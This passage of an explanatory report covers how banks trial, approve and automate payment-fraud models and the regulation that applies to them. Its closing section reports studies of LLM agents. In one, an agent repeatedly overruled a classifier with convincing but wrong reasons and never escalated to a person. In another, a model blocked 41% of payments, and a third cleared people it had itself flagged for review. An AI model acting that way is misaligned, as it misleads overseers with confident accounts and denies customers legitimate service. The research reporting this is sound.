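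Ant's results are easier to interpret because both models could flag the same number of payments. Recall rose from 7.4% to 29.8%, a relative increase of 303%, but the number of missed bad payments fell by only 24%.

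## How is a new model tried on live payments and approved?

A model that did well on past payments may still fail on live ones, for example because some of its data arrive late or because customers react badly to its decisions. Banks therefore give a new model control over payments in stages. They call the current model the champion and the new one the challenger. The challenger first scores payments without affecting them, then decides a small share of them, then a larger share. The bank keeps the champion ready in case it needs to switch back.

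### Shadow running

In shadow running, the challenger scores live payments, and the bank records those scores but acts only on the champion's. *Ship to Production, Darkly* (Nugman, 2022) describes how the anti-fraud team at the delivery firm DoorDash does this in two steps. The team first sends the new model about 1% of traffic and looks for missing data sources, timeouts and configuration errors. It also checks that each feature has the same value in live use as in training. It then raises the share to 100% to measure performance and make sure the extra load does not slow other systems.

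Tests on past payments can easily miss a fault in the live features. Suppose the training data count a customer's payments up to the second, but the live count refreshes only once an hour. A thief's five purchases in ten minutes would stand out in training but look ordinary in service. The bank would find this fault by comparing the live count with one recalculated for the same payment, but not by replaying the training data, where the stored counts are correct.

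At the European bank that handles 4.2 million card payments a day, 1% of traffic is 42,000 payments. That is enough to find a broken feature, but it includes only about 34 frauds. At 100% of traffic there are about 3,400 frauds a day. Both models score the same payments, so the comparison needs fewer frauds than if each model scored different ones. Suppose the challenger alone catches 5% of all frauds and the champion alone catches 2%, so the challenger's recall is three points higher. About 610 frauds would be enough to detect this at the usual standards of a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

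The result is only as reliable as the labels, which the champion's decisions affect. Hand and Crowder showed that such comparisons tend to favour the existing system. Shadow running also cannot show how people would respond to the challenger, because customers don't receive its warnings and thieves don't have to get around it.

DoorDash also runs hand-written rules in shadow, according to *Fighting Fraud at Scale* (Jiang and Upadhyaya, 2026). Staff check how often a rule would have fired, which users it would have affected and whether it overlaps with existing rules. They can write a rule, try it in shadow and put it into service within minutes. In that time they can count the payments the rule would stop, but they cannot tell how many of those are fraudulent because the labels have not arrived.

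Shadow running is widespread. In *From Shadows to Spotlight*, a 2026 conference talk, Degiorgi presents it as the way Swiss Post brings fraud models into service, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls it standard at large payment processors. That paper also points out that such practices have no known error rates, so a bank cannot tell how often they let a bad model through.

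### A better model at the old threshold

A new model can catch more fraud and still cause problems if the bank keeps the old threshold. In *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, Dadok (2018) describes this problem at Sift, which sells fraud scores from 0 to 100 to online businesses. Suppose a client blocks every payment that scores above 95. If 0.5% of payments scored above 95 under the old model and 1.5% do under the new one, the client will block three times as many. If the share falls instead, the client may miss more fraud.

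Sift therefore measures the relative change in the share of payments above each threshold. A rise from 20% to 21% gives investigators 5% more work, while a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% triples it, although both are increases of one percentage point. Before a launch, Sift runs the two models on separate samples of traffic and calculates a confidence interval for the change. With large samples, it uses a normal approximation for the logarithm of the ratio. If *x* payments out of *n* score above the threshold under each model, the standard 95% interval is

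ln( *p*ₙₑw / *p*ₒₗd ) ± 1.96 √( 1/*x*ₙₑw − 1/*n*ₙₑw + 1/*x*ₒₗd − 1/*n*ₒₗd )

where *p* = *x*/*n*. Suppose each sample has 100,000 payments, with 500 above the threshold under the old model and 600 under the new one. The estimated rise is 20%, but the interval runs from 7% to 35%. Sift raises an alarm only when the whole interval lies outside the range it considers acceptable. If that range were ±10%, this result would not trigger an alarm. With 400,000 payments in each sample and the same shares, the interval would narrow to 13–27%, and it would.

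Sift can then rescale the new scores to resemble the old ones, or give its clients a table of new thresholds. A bank that has run both models in shadow can choose a threshold at which the challenger flags the same share of payments as the champion. This also makes the trial fairer, because a model that stops more payments will usually let less fraud through, even if it is no better at recognising fraud.

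### A small share of live decisions

In the next stage, the challenger decides some payments. At the payment firm Adyen, several models for the same step run at once on different shares of traffic (Mora, 2024, *How Adyen does AI*). When staff are confident that a variant does better than the production model, it replaces that model. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a more formal system at Adyen, with "ghost" models that run in shadow, challengers and a principal model, but cites no source for it.

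Adyen also lets merchants run such trials on their own fraud settings, as its *Run A/B test experiments* explains. If a merchant puts 20% of transactions into an experiment, Adyen randomly assigns 10% to the current settings and 10% to the new ones. The merchant can then compare the shares of payments that were blocked by the fraud controls, refused by card issuers, completed, or later reported as fraudulent. The merchant can stop the experiment at any time. Some rules in the new settings that would ask for extra authentication do not work during an experiment. This could distort the comparison, because the merchant may not be testing the settings as they would run after launch.

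A live trial provides labels that no earlier stage could. When the challenger approves a payment that the champion would have blocked, the payment goes through and the bank eventually finds out whether it was fraudulent. Deliveroo's *3DS rule experimentation and optimization* (2023) describes similar tests from late 2022. The food-delivery firm exempted one group of users from a rule requiring 3DS, an extra identity check for online card payments, and kept the rule for a control group. A shadow test could not have shown what the exempted users would do without the check.

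The trial also puts customers at risk from faults that earlier stages missed. *Building a reactive Fraud Prevention Platform*, by the British bank Monzo, describes a safeguard the bank uses. Each type of action, such as opening a fraud investigation, can have a rate limit. If the system exceeds the limit, it stops taking that action and alerts an engineer. A bug that flagged every payment would then affect, say, hundreds of customers instead of millions. But a real wave of fraud could also exceed the limit, so the engineer has to be able to raise it quickly.

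### How large must the trial be?

Suppose the champion has a recall of *R*₁ and the challenger *R*₂, and each handles its own random group of payments. To detect the difference under the same standards as before, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *R*₁(1 − *R*₁) + *R*₂(1 − *R*₂) ] / (*R*₁ − *R*₂)²

frauds. To tell 80% from 83%, this comes to 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.141) / 0.0009, or about 2,600. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, the bank needs 1.3 million payments in each group to collect that many. Because the difference is squared, small improvements take enormous trials to confirm:

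| Challenger's recall, against 80% | Frauds in each group | Payments in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 100,000 |
| 85% | 900 | 450,000 |
| 83% | 2,600 | 1.3 million |
| 81% | 24,600 | 12.3 million |

The rarer fraud is, the more payments a trial needs. Monzo reports one fraud in 10,000 transactions, which would raise the number needed from 1.3 million to 26 million. Stripe's *How we built it* gives a rate of about one in 1,000 for online payments. It also reports that Stripe's engineers redesigned their model to remove one component, because simply deleting it would have cut recall by 1.5%, which they considered unacceptable. If that meant a fall from 80% to 78.5%, a live trial would need about 11,500 frauds, or 11.5 million payments, in each group to detect it. A small bank might never have enough payments to do so.

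These figures assume that the bank can identify every fraud, including those it blocked. In practice it mostly learns about the frauds it let through. It can still compare the models by the number of frauds they missed, because randomly assigned groups should attract about the same amount of attempted fraud. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, a recall of 80% means 400 missed frauds per million payments and a recall of 83% means 340. Detecting that gap takes about 1.6 million payments in each group instead of 1.3 million, because the number of attempted frauds also varies by chance.

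If the European bank put 5% of its payments in each group, it would collect 2,600 frauds per group in 16 days, but it would have to wait for customers to report the ones it missed. Adyen advises merchants to run an experiment for at least a month to get accurate fraud rates. If reports came in at the pace Han and colleagues measured at Ant, more than a third of the frauds would still be unreported on the last day of that month. The delay affects both groups, so the comparison could still be fair, but it would rest on less evidence than the merchant might think.

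Another error is stopping the test too early. Adyen updates the results every 15 minutes, which makes it tempting to stop as soon as the new settings are ahead. Someone who checks for a significant difference ten times at even intervals, and stops as soon as they find one, has about a 19% risk of a false finding instead of 5%. To avoid this, the bank can fix the end date in advance or use newer statistical methods that stay valid however often the results are checked. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* recommends considering these methods for this kind of monitoring.

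Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, found that 58% of the firm's trials were flat or inconclusive, wasting more than 20 weeks a year. These trials tested ways of getting genuine payments authorised, where each result is known within seconds. Fraud is rarer and takes longer to confirm, so fraud trials are probably inconclusive more often. To reduce this waste, Egg estimated results from past payments for which Adyen had chosen the action at random, weighting them much as Stripe weighted the suspicious payments it let through. The estimates correlated strongly with the results of live trials, so a firm could use them to drop weak candidates early.

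### When thieves move between the groups

The comparison is fair only if one group's results do not affect the other's, and thieves who retry can violate this condition. Suppose 1,000 thieves use stolen cards in a way that the challenger always blocks and the champion always approves, and the bank assigns each payment to one of the models at random. About 500 thieves get the champion first and succeed. The other 500 try again, and about half of them now get the champion. If they all keep trying, nearly all 1,000 succeed.

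The bank would count 1,000 missed frauds for the champion and none for the challenger. If thieves could not switch, the counts would be 500 and zero. Switching therefore doubles the challenger's apparent advantage in the trial, which prevents almost no fraud.

Assigning cards instead of payments solves this problem, because the same model then scores every attempt on a card. Adyen's instructions describe a split by transaction, whereas Deliveroo divided its users and mentions the choice of what to randomise as a complication. Even with a split by card, a gang with many cards can still move between groups. If it has 1,000 cards and time for 200 successful purchases, it will abandon the cards that fail and use the ones that work, so nearly all 200 purchases will fall in the champion's group.

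Contamination can also hide a real improvement. If the challenger exposes a fraudulent shop and the bank adds it to a blocklist that covers all customers, the champion's group benefits too. The two groups then have similar losses, although only one model found the fraud.

To limit these effects, the bank can put linked cards, devices and receiving accounts in the same group. This leaves fewer independent pieces of evidence. If each linked set contains *m* frauds and the model's successes within a set have a correlation of *r*, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many frauds. With five frauds per set and a correlation of 0.3, that is 2.2 times as many, or about 5,800 in each group.

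The bank should also keep scoring every payment with both models during the trial, while acting on only one of the two scores. It can then count the payments in each group that either model flags as suspicious. These counts should be nearly equal at first. If they later diverge, thieves are probably moving from one group to the other.

### Wider use and a way back

Giving the challenger a larger share of payments tests the bank's capacity to handle its interventions. If it intervenes in 0.5% of payments, deciding 5% of the European bank's traffic produces about 1,050 interventions a day. If each took twice as long as usual to check, investigators could cope with that number, but not with the 21,000 a day produced by deciding all traffic. A larger share also includes enough payments from small groups of customers, such as new account holders, to measure their false-positive rates.

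Criminals may respond only once the new model protects every card, because a trial on 5% of cards gives them little reason to change their methods. The gain in a trial could therefore shrink after launch. To check, the bank can leave a small random group of cards on the old model for some weeks, although those customers may get worse protection.

Frequent retraining complicates this sequence. Adyen retrains its models every week by default, so a model could be several versions out of date by the end of a month-long trial. Such a trial can support approval of the method used to build the models, but each weekly version then needs quicker checks, such as a test on recent payments and a comparison of scores at the current threshold.

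To go back to an old model, engineers at DoorDash can turn off the new code path without installing new software. But Goldstein (2022), in *Continuous ML Improvements @ Sift Scale*, warns that changes to how a system calculates and stores features can make going back harder. For example, if the new version records a customer's usual spending in cents and the old one expects euros, then after a switch back the old model would use spending figures that are 100 times too high. The bank should therefore keep the old features running alongside the new ones, and practise the switch before it needs it. Someone also has to find and release any accounts the new model has already frozen, because switching back does not unfreeze them.

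### Who approves the model in the US?

A live trial involves decisions about real customers, so the challenger needs limited approval before the trial and full approval before it replaces the current model. The main official US guidance on these decisions is SR 26-2. Three banking regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change, which included withdrawing a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

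The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Boosted trees that produce fraud scores clearly fit this definition. The guidance excludes rule-based processes with no such theory behind them, such as a hand-written rule that blocks payments from unsecured websites. It also excludes generative AI (systems that create content) and agentic AI (systems that act on their own), but doesn't define either term. This makes it somewhat unclear whether the guidance covers models like Visa's TREASURE, which was trained much like a language model but can be used as an ordinary fraud detector.

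The scrutiny a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines exposure (how much business its output affects) with purpose. A model that scores every card payment would rank high on exposure. One that only sorts a short list of alerts for investigators might not, and the bank might then need to do little more than list it and monitor its performance. Complexity and poor data increase the risk at any level of materiality.

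The agencies expect "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and the standing to get changes made. For example, if a reviewer finds that one feature uses fraud reports made after the payment, but works for the manager whose bonus depends on the launch, the fault may not be fixed. The agencies still consider the rigour of the review more important than the reviewers' position in the organisation.

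Validation has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the design, including the choice of data and assumptions. For models with little theory behind them, the agencies accept that comparing them with other models, or measuring which features drive their scores, may be more practical. A fraud reviewer would also question the assumption that undisputed payments are genuine.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. For a fraud model, that means recall and false alarms once the labels have arrived.
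- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or conditions change.

The guidance allows for limited data but does not explain how to analyse outcomes that arrive months late or, for blocked payments, never arrive, so banks have to work that out themselves.

Validation normally comes before first use, but the agencies accept exceptions for an urgent business need. The bank should then tell those affected about the model's limitations and add controls. For instance, a bank facing a new kind of account takeover might let an unvalidated model hold payments above €1,000 for a phone check, and review the model's alerts every day. Such exceptions matter in fraud detection because a bank's own quality checks can delay a finished model for a long time.

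Models bought from a vendor need validation too, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret. The bank should understand the model's design, data and performance as far as it can, monitor the results and document any adjustments it makes. It can also run the model on its own past payments, which doesn't require access to the code or training data. Sift's experience suggests checking vendor upgrades as well, because an upgrade can change overnight how many payments exceed the bank's threshold.

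### Is SR 26-2 an improvement?

The flexibility suits fraud detection in some ways. Criminals may change their methods before a validation committee finishes its review, and a rule that treated every weekly retraining as a new model would leave banks with older defences. Tying scrutiny to materiality also lets reviewers spend their time on the models that decide the most payments. Smaller banks had apparently found the old approach burdensome. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulator had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

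The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller ones with unusually complex or widespread models may find it relevant. It sets no enforceable standards, and failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", so a validator who wants to stop a launch cannot warn that examiners will object to departures from it. A general rule from 2021 already said that guidance was not binding, so the legal change is smaller than it looks. The agencies can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that the bank becomes unsafe.

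Leaving out rule-based systems is harder to defend. The filter that froze benefit accounts at Bank of America led to $225 million in fines, but it would probably not count as a model under the 2026 definition. The agencies also define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A frozen account may cost the bank almost nothing yet leave a customer unable to buy food, so a bank that followed the definition literally could underestimate the harm. Consumer law still applies, but it usually takes effect after the customer has been harmed.

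The gap for generative and agentic AI may be temporary. In April 2026, the agencies planned to ask for comments on how banks use AI. In the meantime, they expect banks to use their own risk management for these systems.

### The UK and the EU

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, takes a stricter approach in its supervisory statement SS1/23. Since May 2024, the statement has applied to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. It does not cover other banks, however many payments their fraud models score. The US limit on which banks are covered is based mainly on size.

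SS1/23 covers AI models. It asks banks to have models independently validated and to name a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk, which makes it clearer who is accountable if a fraud model fails. Vendor models have to meet the same standards as the bank's own. Handwritten rules are not models under SS1/23 either, but it asks banks to consider applying relevant parts of the framework to rules that are complex and materially affect decisions. A filter like Bank of America's could fall into that group.

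The EU's AI Act regulates uses of AI rather than how banks manage their models. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight are due to apply to the high-risk systems from December 2027. The exception matters most for systems that screen loan applications, because a model that only scores payments for fraud does not assess creditworthiness anyway.

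The exception depends on how the bank uses the score. A bank that used a fraud score to decide who could afford a loan would be assessing creditworthiness and could lose the exception. Even with the exception, the bank must still follow other laws, including the limits on what a model may do without human involvement.

The AI Act therefore adds little to the approval of a payment-fraud model. SS1/23 adds a good deal at the banks it covers, and SR 26-2 offers advice. None of the three sets a minimum recall or a maximum number of false alarms.

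### What could an approval record contain?

A bank has to choose those limits itself and write them down before it sees the results. The record below is an example with an invented bank, names and figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Card model 7, to replace card model 6 |
| Permitted use | Scoring card payments before authorisation; not bank transfers |
| Minimum recall | Lower end of the 95% interval at least 78%. Result: 82% (80.5–83.5%) on 2,600 past frauds, with labels at least 90 days old. Pass |
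| Minimum value detection rate | 65%. Result: 71%. Pass |
| Maximum false alarms | 0.5% of genuine payments. Result: 0.46%. Pass |
| Live trial | No more reported fraud than under model 6. Result: 345 against 402 per million, on 1.7 million payments each. Pass |
| Segment check: fraud type | Recall on account takeovers at least 55%. Result: 61%. Pass |
| Segment check: customers | No group's false-positive rate above 1.5 times the overall rate. Result: 0.92% for customers who joined within three months. Fail |
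| Condition of approval | For those customers, ask for confirmation by text instead of blocking |
| Owner | Maria Keane, head of card fraud |
| Validator | Daniel Osei, who does not report to Keane and can refuse approval |
| Immediate return to model 6 | If model 7 blocks more than 1% of payments over 15 minutes, or leaves more than 0.5% unscored over an hour |
| Withdrawal | If recall, measured after 90 days, is below 78% for two months running |
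| Expiry | After 12 months, or on any change of use |

The minimum applies to the lower end of the interval, so a model cannot pass because of a lucky result in a small test. A measured recall of 79% on 400 frauds would fail, because the lower end of the interval is 75%.

Model 7 fails one check because its false-alarm rate for new customers is twice the usual rate. Osei still approves it, on the condition that new customers are sent a text message when a payment is flagged instead of having it refused, because a text does them much less harm. Osei could reasonably have insisted on retraining the model instead, so the record should include the reasons for the decision.

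The 1% limit would stop a faulty model within minutes, but a large attack could also push the share of blocked payments above it. Returning to model 6 during an attack might be a costly mistake. The bank therefore needs someone on duty at all hours who can tell an attack from a faulty model and has Keane's authority to keep model 7 running.

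## Which decisions may the model take without a person?

Even if a model ranks payments well, the bank may not have enough evidence to act on the ranking without human review. Suppose the model gives very low scores to 800,000 of a million payments. These payments are probably safer than the rest, but the ranking alone does not show whether one in 10,000 of them is fraudulent or one in 200. To estimate that rate, the bank needs recent, correct labels for a representative sample of low-scoring payments. Investigators' work does not provide such a sample because they mostly check high-scoring payments.

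### Score bands and random audits

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, treats automation as a permission that the bank renews only while the evidence supports it. Two thresholds divide payments into three bands. The model approves the lowest band and blocks the highest, and investigators check the middle one. The bank sets separate limits on the share of automatic approvals that are fraudulent and the share of automatic blocks that are genuine. In each period, such as a day, it then takes these steps:

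1. Pick payments for audit at random, each with the same probability whatever its score.
2. Collect the audit results that have arrived so far, which label delay has made some days old.
3. For each possible threshold, count the errors among audited payments in that band and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate.
4. Add an allowance for how much the error rate may have risen since those audits.
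5. Automate the widest band whose total stays within the bank's limit, and send everything else to investigators.

Deng reports one day of the IEEE-CIS card payments, with a 2% limit on fraud among approvals. In the candidate band, 6,643 audit results had arrived, on average 15 days old, and 85 of them were frauds. The upper limit on the band's estimated fraud rate was therefore 1.906%, so the band qualified with no allowance for change. The model approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and left 490 to investigators, who also had to audit 308 of the approved ones, making 798 payments to check. Of the 2,777 approved payments, 41 (1.48%) were fraudulent.

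Audits use the same staff time that automation is meant to save, so Deng counts audits and other manual checks against one limit. When labels arrived three days late, auditing 5% of the IEEE-CIS payments left investigators with 27.0% of all payments to check. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because the extra evidence justified more automation, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%.

### Why old labels cannot guarantee today's risk

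The allowance for change has to come from an assumption. Deng proves that no procedure can guarantee the error rate of today's automatic decisions without one.

Suppose a procedure uses everything the bank knows, including all scores and labels received so far, to approve a group of today's payments whose own labels have not arrived. That information is consistent with every payment in the group being genuine, and also with every one being fraudulent. The procedure would approve the group in either case, so a guarantee that less than 2% of it is fraudulent would be false in the second. The bank can avoid this only by automating nothing or by assuming that the second case is impossible.

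Small shifts toward fraud are plausible, though a total switch is implausible. If criminals discover today how to make stolen-card purchases that score low, last month's audits will not include any of those purchases, and the distribution of scores might not change either.

Deng's assumption is that the error rate has risen by no more than *L* per period, on average, since the audits. If *U* is the upper limit calculated from the audits, *g* their average age and *α* the bank's limit, the bank may automate a band when

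*U* + *Lg* ≤ *α*

On the IEEE-CIS day, *U* was 1.906%, *g* was 15.21 days and *α* was 2%, so the band would have qualified only if *L* was at most 0.006 percentage points a day. With Deng's method, the chance of ever automating a band that exceeds the limit stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, if the assumption holds, the audits are random and the bank fixes its candidate thresholds in advance.

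Someone at the bank must choose *L* before seeing the audit errors, and there may be little to base it on. Deng tried to estimate it from the datasets' earlier periods, but those periods had too few audits to give a useful figure. In a simulation with bands slightly over the limit, the method automated an unsafe band in up to 99.96% of cases without the allowance. Half the correct allowance reduced this to 61%, and the full allowance reduced it to 4%. One and a half times the correct allowance almost eliminated the error, but the method then approved only 1.2% of safe bands, compared with 29.5% at the correct value.

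### How many audits does it take?

In the simplest case, the audits find no fraud, the bank tests one threshold once, and it makes no allowance for change. If a share *α* of approved payments were fraudulent, the chance of *n* random audits finding none would be (1 − *α*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true share is lower, this chance must be at most 5%, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *α*)

For *α* = 0.5%, the answer is 598 audits. Under Deng's formulas, each complication raises the number:

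| Situation, with a limit of 0.5% | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| No fraud found, one test, no allowance | 598 |
| The same, but one fraud found | about 1,150 |
| No fraud found, but the allowance uses up half the limit | 1,197 |
| No fraud found, 40 thresholds tested for each automatic action, first period | 1,572 |
| The same, in the 30th period | 2,929 |

The last two figures are higher because the method divides the 5% risk of a wrong decision among all the thresholds and periods.

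At the European bank that handles 4.2 million payments a day, 3,000 audits would be less than 0.1% of a day's payments. But a 0.5% limit would be useless there, because only 0.08% of the bank's payments are fraudulent and it could approve every one and stay within the limit. To show that fewer than 0.02% of approvals were fraudulent, the bank would need to audit about 15,000 of them and find no fraud.

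### What happened on real datasets

Deng tested the method on two sets of card payments and on Elliptic++, a set of Bitcoin transactions labelled as licit or illicit:

| Dataset | Fraud or illicit share in test data | Limit for approvals | Cases automated | Cases people must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 3.7% | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB | 0.15% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | 6.3% | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

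The last two columns add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated cases.

These results are for an allowance of zero, which assumes that risk never rises after the audits. With an allowance of 0.05 percentage points a day, automation on IEEE-CIS fell from 84.4% to 5.4%, and with 0.1 points a day it stopped. Deng also simulated the audits by revealing the datasets' own labels for randomly chosen payments after a set delay, so the results don't account for mistakes by real investigators.

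A low fraud rate among approvals can still mean many missed frauds. On IEEE-CIS, about 1.4% of automatic approvals were fraudulent, which was within the limit. These approvals included roughly 3,900 of the 12,249 frauds, so nearly a third of all frauds went through without an investigator's decision. The limit also does not account for amounts. On the ULB data, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the payments approved.

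In a further test, on the synthetic Bank Account Fraud applications, Deng predicted that the largest allowance would end automation, but the model still decided 99.2% of cases. This was probably because only 1.3% of the applications were fraudulent, so approving every application would have satisfied the 2% limit.

No large bank could check 24% of its payments by hand. At the European bank, that would be a million checks a day, compared with 21,000 at Ant's rate of intervention. Deng's main tests used audit rates of 10–30% because the datasets were small, and the number of audits matters more than their share of traffic. For a large bank, the useful part of the framework is probably the regular random audit of automatic approvals, not the rule that people check everything else.

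### How well do investigators judge the uncertain cases?

Sending uncertain payments to people helps only if people can judge them. Two experiments involving the fraud-detection firm Feedzai tested this by having the same three professional analysts judge past payments to an online retailer, mostly ones for which the model's prediction was uncertain.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed the analysts only the payment details, then added the model's score, and then an explanation of the score. The explanation listed the six features that raised or lowered the score most, calculated by one of three common methods. Half the payments were fraudulent, and each condition had 200 or 300 payments.

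*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. It kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, used 500 payments per condition and let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague.

| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Recall, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Recall, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 |
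|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62% | 36% | 60 | 77% | 49% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51% | 25% | 45 | 82% | 49% | 51 |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 38–41% | 58–67 |

In both experiments, the score made analysts faster, but their accuracy fell by 11 points in 2021 and rose by almost 6 in 2022. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate in 2021 misled analysts who were used to seeing much less fraud.

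The fraud rate explains only part of the difference. If analysts had kept their 2021 recall and false-positive rate with 15% fraud, their accuracy with the details alone would have been about 77%, the same as in 2022. With the score, it would have been about 72%, compared with 82% in 2022. The 2021 fall may have been partly chance, since its p-value of 0.08 is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Practice may also have contributed, because the analysts went through the stages in the same order each time and had already used the scores in one experiment before 2022.

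Neither experiment gives a bank much reason to add these explanations. In 2021, they produced a small gain over the score alone, but it was not statistically significant. In 2022, Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions and found no significant improvement, while the explanations slowed analysts down. Explanations made of randomly chosen features worked about as well as real ones. Yet the analysts felt sure of their decision 27–36% of the time with a real explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone.

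The low recall is more worrying than the dispute over explanations. Even in their best condition, the analysts missed about half the frauds. In the 2022 experiment, approving every payment would have been more accurate than the analysts were, at 85%. These were the hardest payments, and an analyst who phones the customer would probably do better. But if auditors spot only half of all frauds, a bank with 598 clean audits can conclude only that the fraud rate is below about 1%, not 0.5%. A bank should therefore contact the customers in its audit sample, or wait for their fraud reports, before counting a payment as genuine.

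Data on three analysts at one retailer are weak evidence about investigators in general, and other public data are scarce. *PixSim*, the simulator of instant payments, had no public source for review times, so it assumed a median of six minutes. It also assumed that investigators stop 85% of the account takeovers they review but only 55% of the scams.

### Matching cases to investigators

If some investigators are better at scams and others at account takeovers, a bank could catch more fraud by considering these strengths when it assigns cases. It should assign a whole batch at once. Suppose Ana judges 95% of takeovers and 90% of scams correctly, Ben judges 85% of takeovers and 50% of scams correctly, and each has time for one case. If a takeover arrives first and goes to Ana because she is better at takeovers, Ben gets the scam, and together they make 1.45 correct decisions on average. Giving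 Ana the scam and Ben the takeover raises the average to 1.75. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for research on assigning cases to investigators, includes a method that optimises the whole batch.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trained one model to estimate the probability of fraud and another to estimate how likely each analyst was to judge a case correctly. A solver then assigned the cases without exceeding any analyst's daily capacity. The method can learn from ordinary bank records because it needs only one analyst's verdict per case.

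Researchers tested the new assignment method on alerts from the Bank Account Fraud data, in six scenarios with different alert volumes and costs. The method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one typical scenario, the cost per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counting as 1, was 4.0 with random assignment and 3.4 with the new method. In another scenario, the method was not clearly better than random assignment. All nine analysts were simulated, with error rates generated by a formula, so the gain with a real team is unknown.

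Alves and colleagues also point out that the best analyst may receive the hardest cases and then look worse in performance reviews. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some random cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh data on each person's skills.

### Can language models review alerts?

Several groups have built agents based on large language models that look up a customer's records, weigh the evidence and write a verdict, but few have published the figures a bank would need. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 sources on fraud and investigation and found that none gave a clear figure for the time or money spent per decision, or any evidence of calibration.

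Two tests on synthetic payments reached opposite conclusions. In one, *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025), an agent investigated the 1,500 payments closest to a fraud model's threshold in each of two datasets. The agent wrote and ran its own code, drew charts and interpreted them. Its verdicts raised the whole system's recall from 68.0% to 74.3% on one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% on the other, and also removed false alarms. Each investigation used more than 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of input on average. One dataset was Sparkov, where Wu found fraud unusually easy to detect, so real cases might be harder.

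In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave an agent 60 uncertain cases, half of them fraudulent. The agent got 65.0% right, while treating every classifier score of at least 0.5 as fraud got 71.7% right. The agent overruled the classifier eight times, each time to clear a payment, and was wrong six times. It gave a coherent reason every time, which shows that a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong decision. It never passed a case to a person, though it could have. The difference of four cases in 60 could easily be chance, and the agent used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that newer ones far outperform.

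Evidence from real payments comes from Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, who tested language models on 16,140 payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They publish only differences from a boosted-tree model, in percentage points. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of their three language models in the full system, were:

| System | Precision | Recall | Value detection rate | Share blocked |
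|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, trained once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Boosted trees, retrained periodically | +4.2 | +4.1 | +3.9 | 5.0% |
| Language model, current payment only | −8.0 | −21.6 | −35.7 | 2.2% |
| Language model with customer history | −0.9 | +5.0 | −7.6 | 6.0% |
| The same, with tested rules | +4.5 | +12.3 | +11.7 | 6.1% |

Another language model wrote the rules in the last row. Each week it reviewed confirmed errors and proposed corrections. An ordinary program tested each proposed rule against past labels, and the rules that passed could change only borderline decisions. When the researchers instead let models keep written lessons without testing them, one model, GPT-5.4, ended up blocking 41% of payments.

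The full system had clearly higher recall than the retrained trees, but it also blocked more payments. Its advantage in precision was too small to rule out chance. The system took 1.45 seconds per payment on average, far too long for a 200-millisecond limit, so Tan and colleagues intend it for selected risky or ambiguous payments.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) measures missed cases more carefully in a related task, checking whether a customer is really the person named on a sanctions list. Huyut tested three open models on synthetic customers under a written bank policy. The models sent far fewer innocent customers for further review than a simple rule based on dates of birth. The best model sent 7, while the rule sent 298. But the models wrongly cleared 1.5–2.2% of the listed people.

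Huyut registered a safety test in advance, and all three models passed it, but only because 21 test customers had wrongly constructed birth dates. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody and every model failed. One model cleared some people after writing that they needed further review. Huyut concludes that such models should run only after a fixed date check, with every doubtful name sent to a person.

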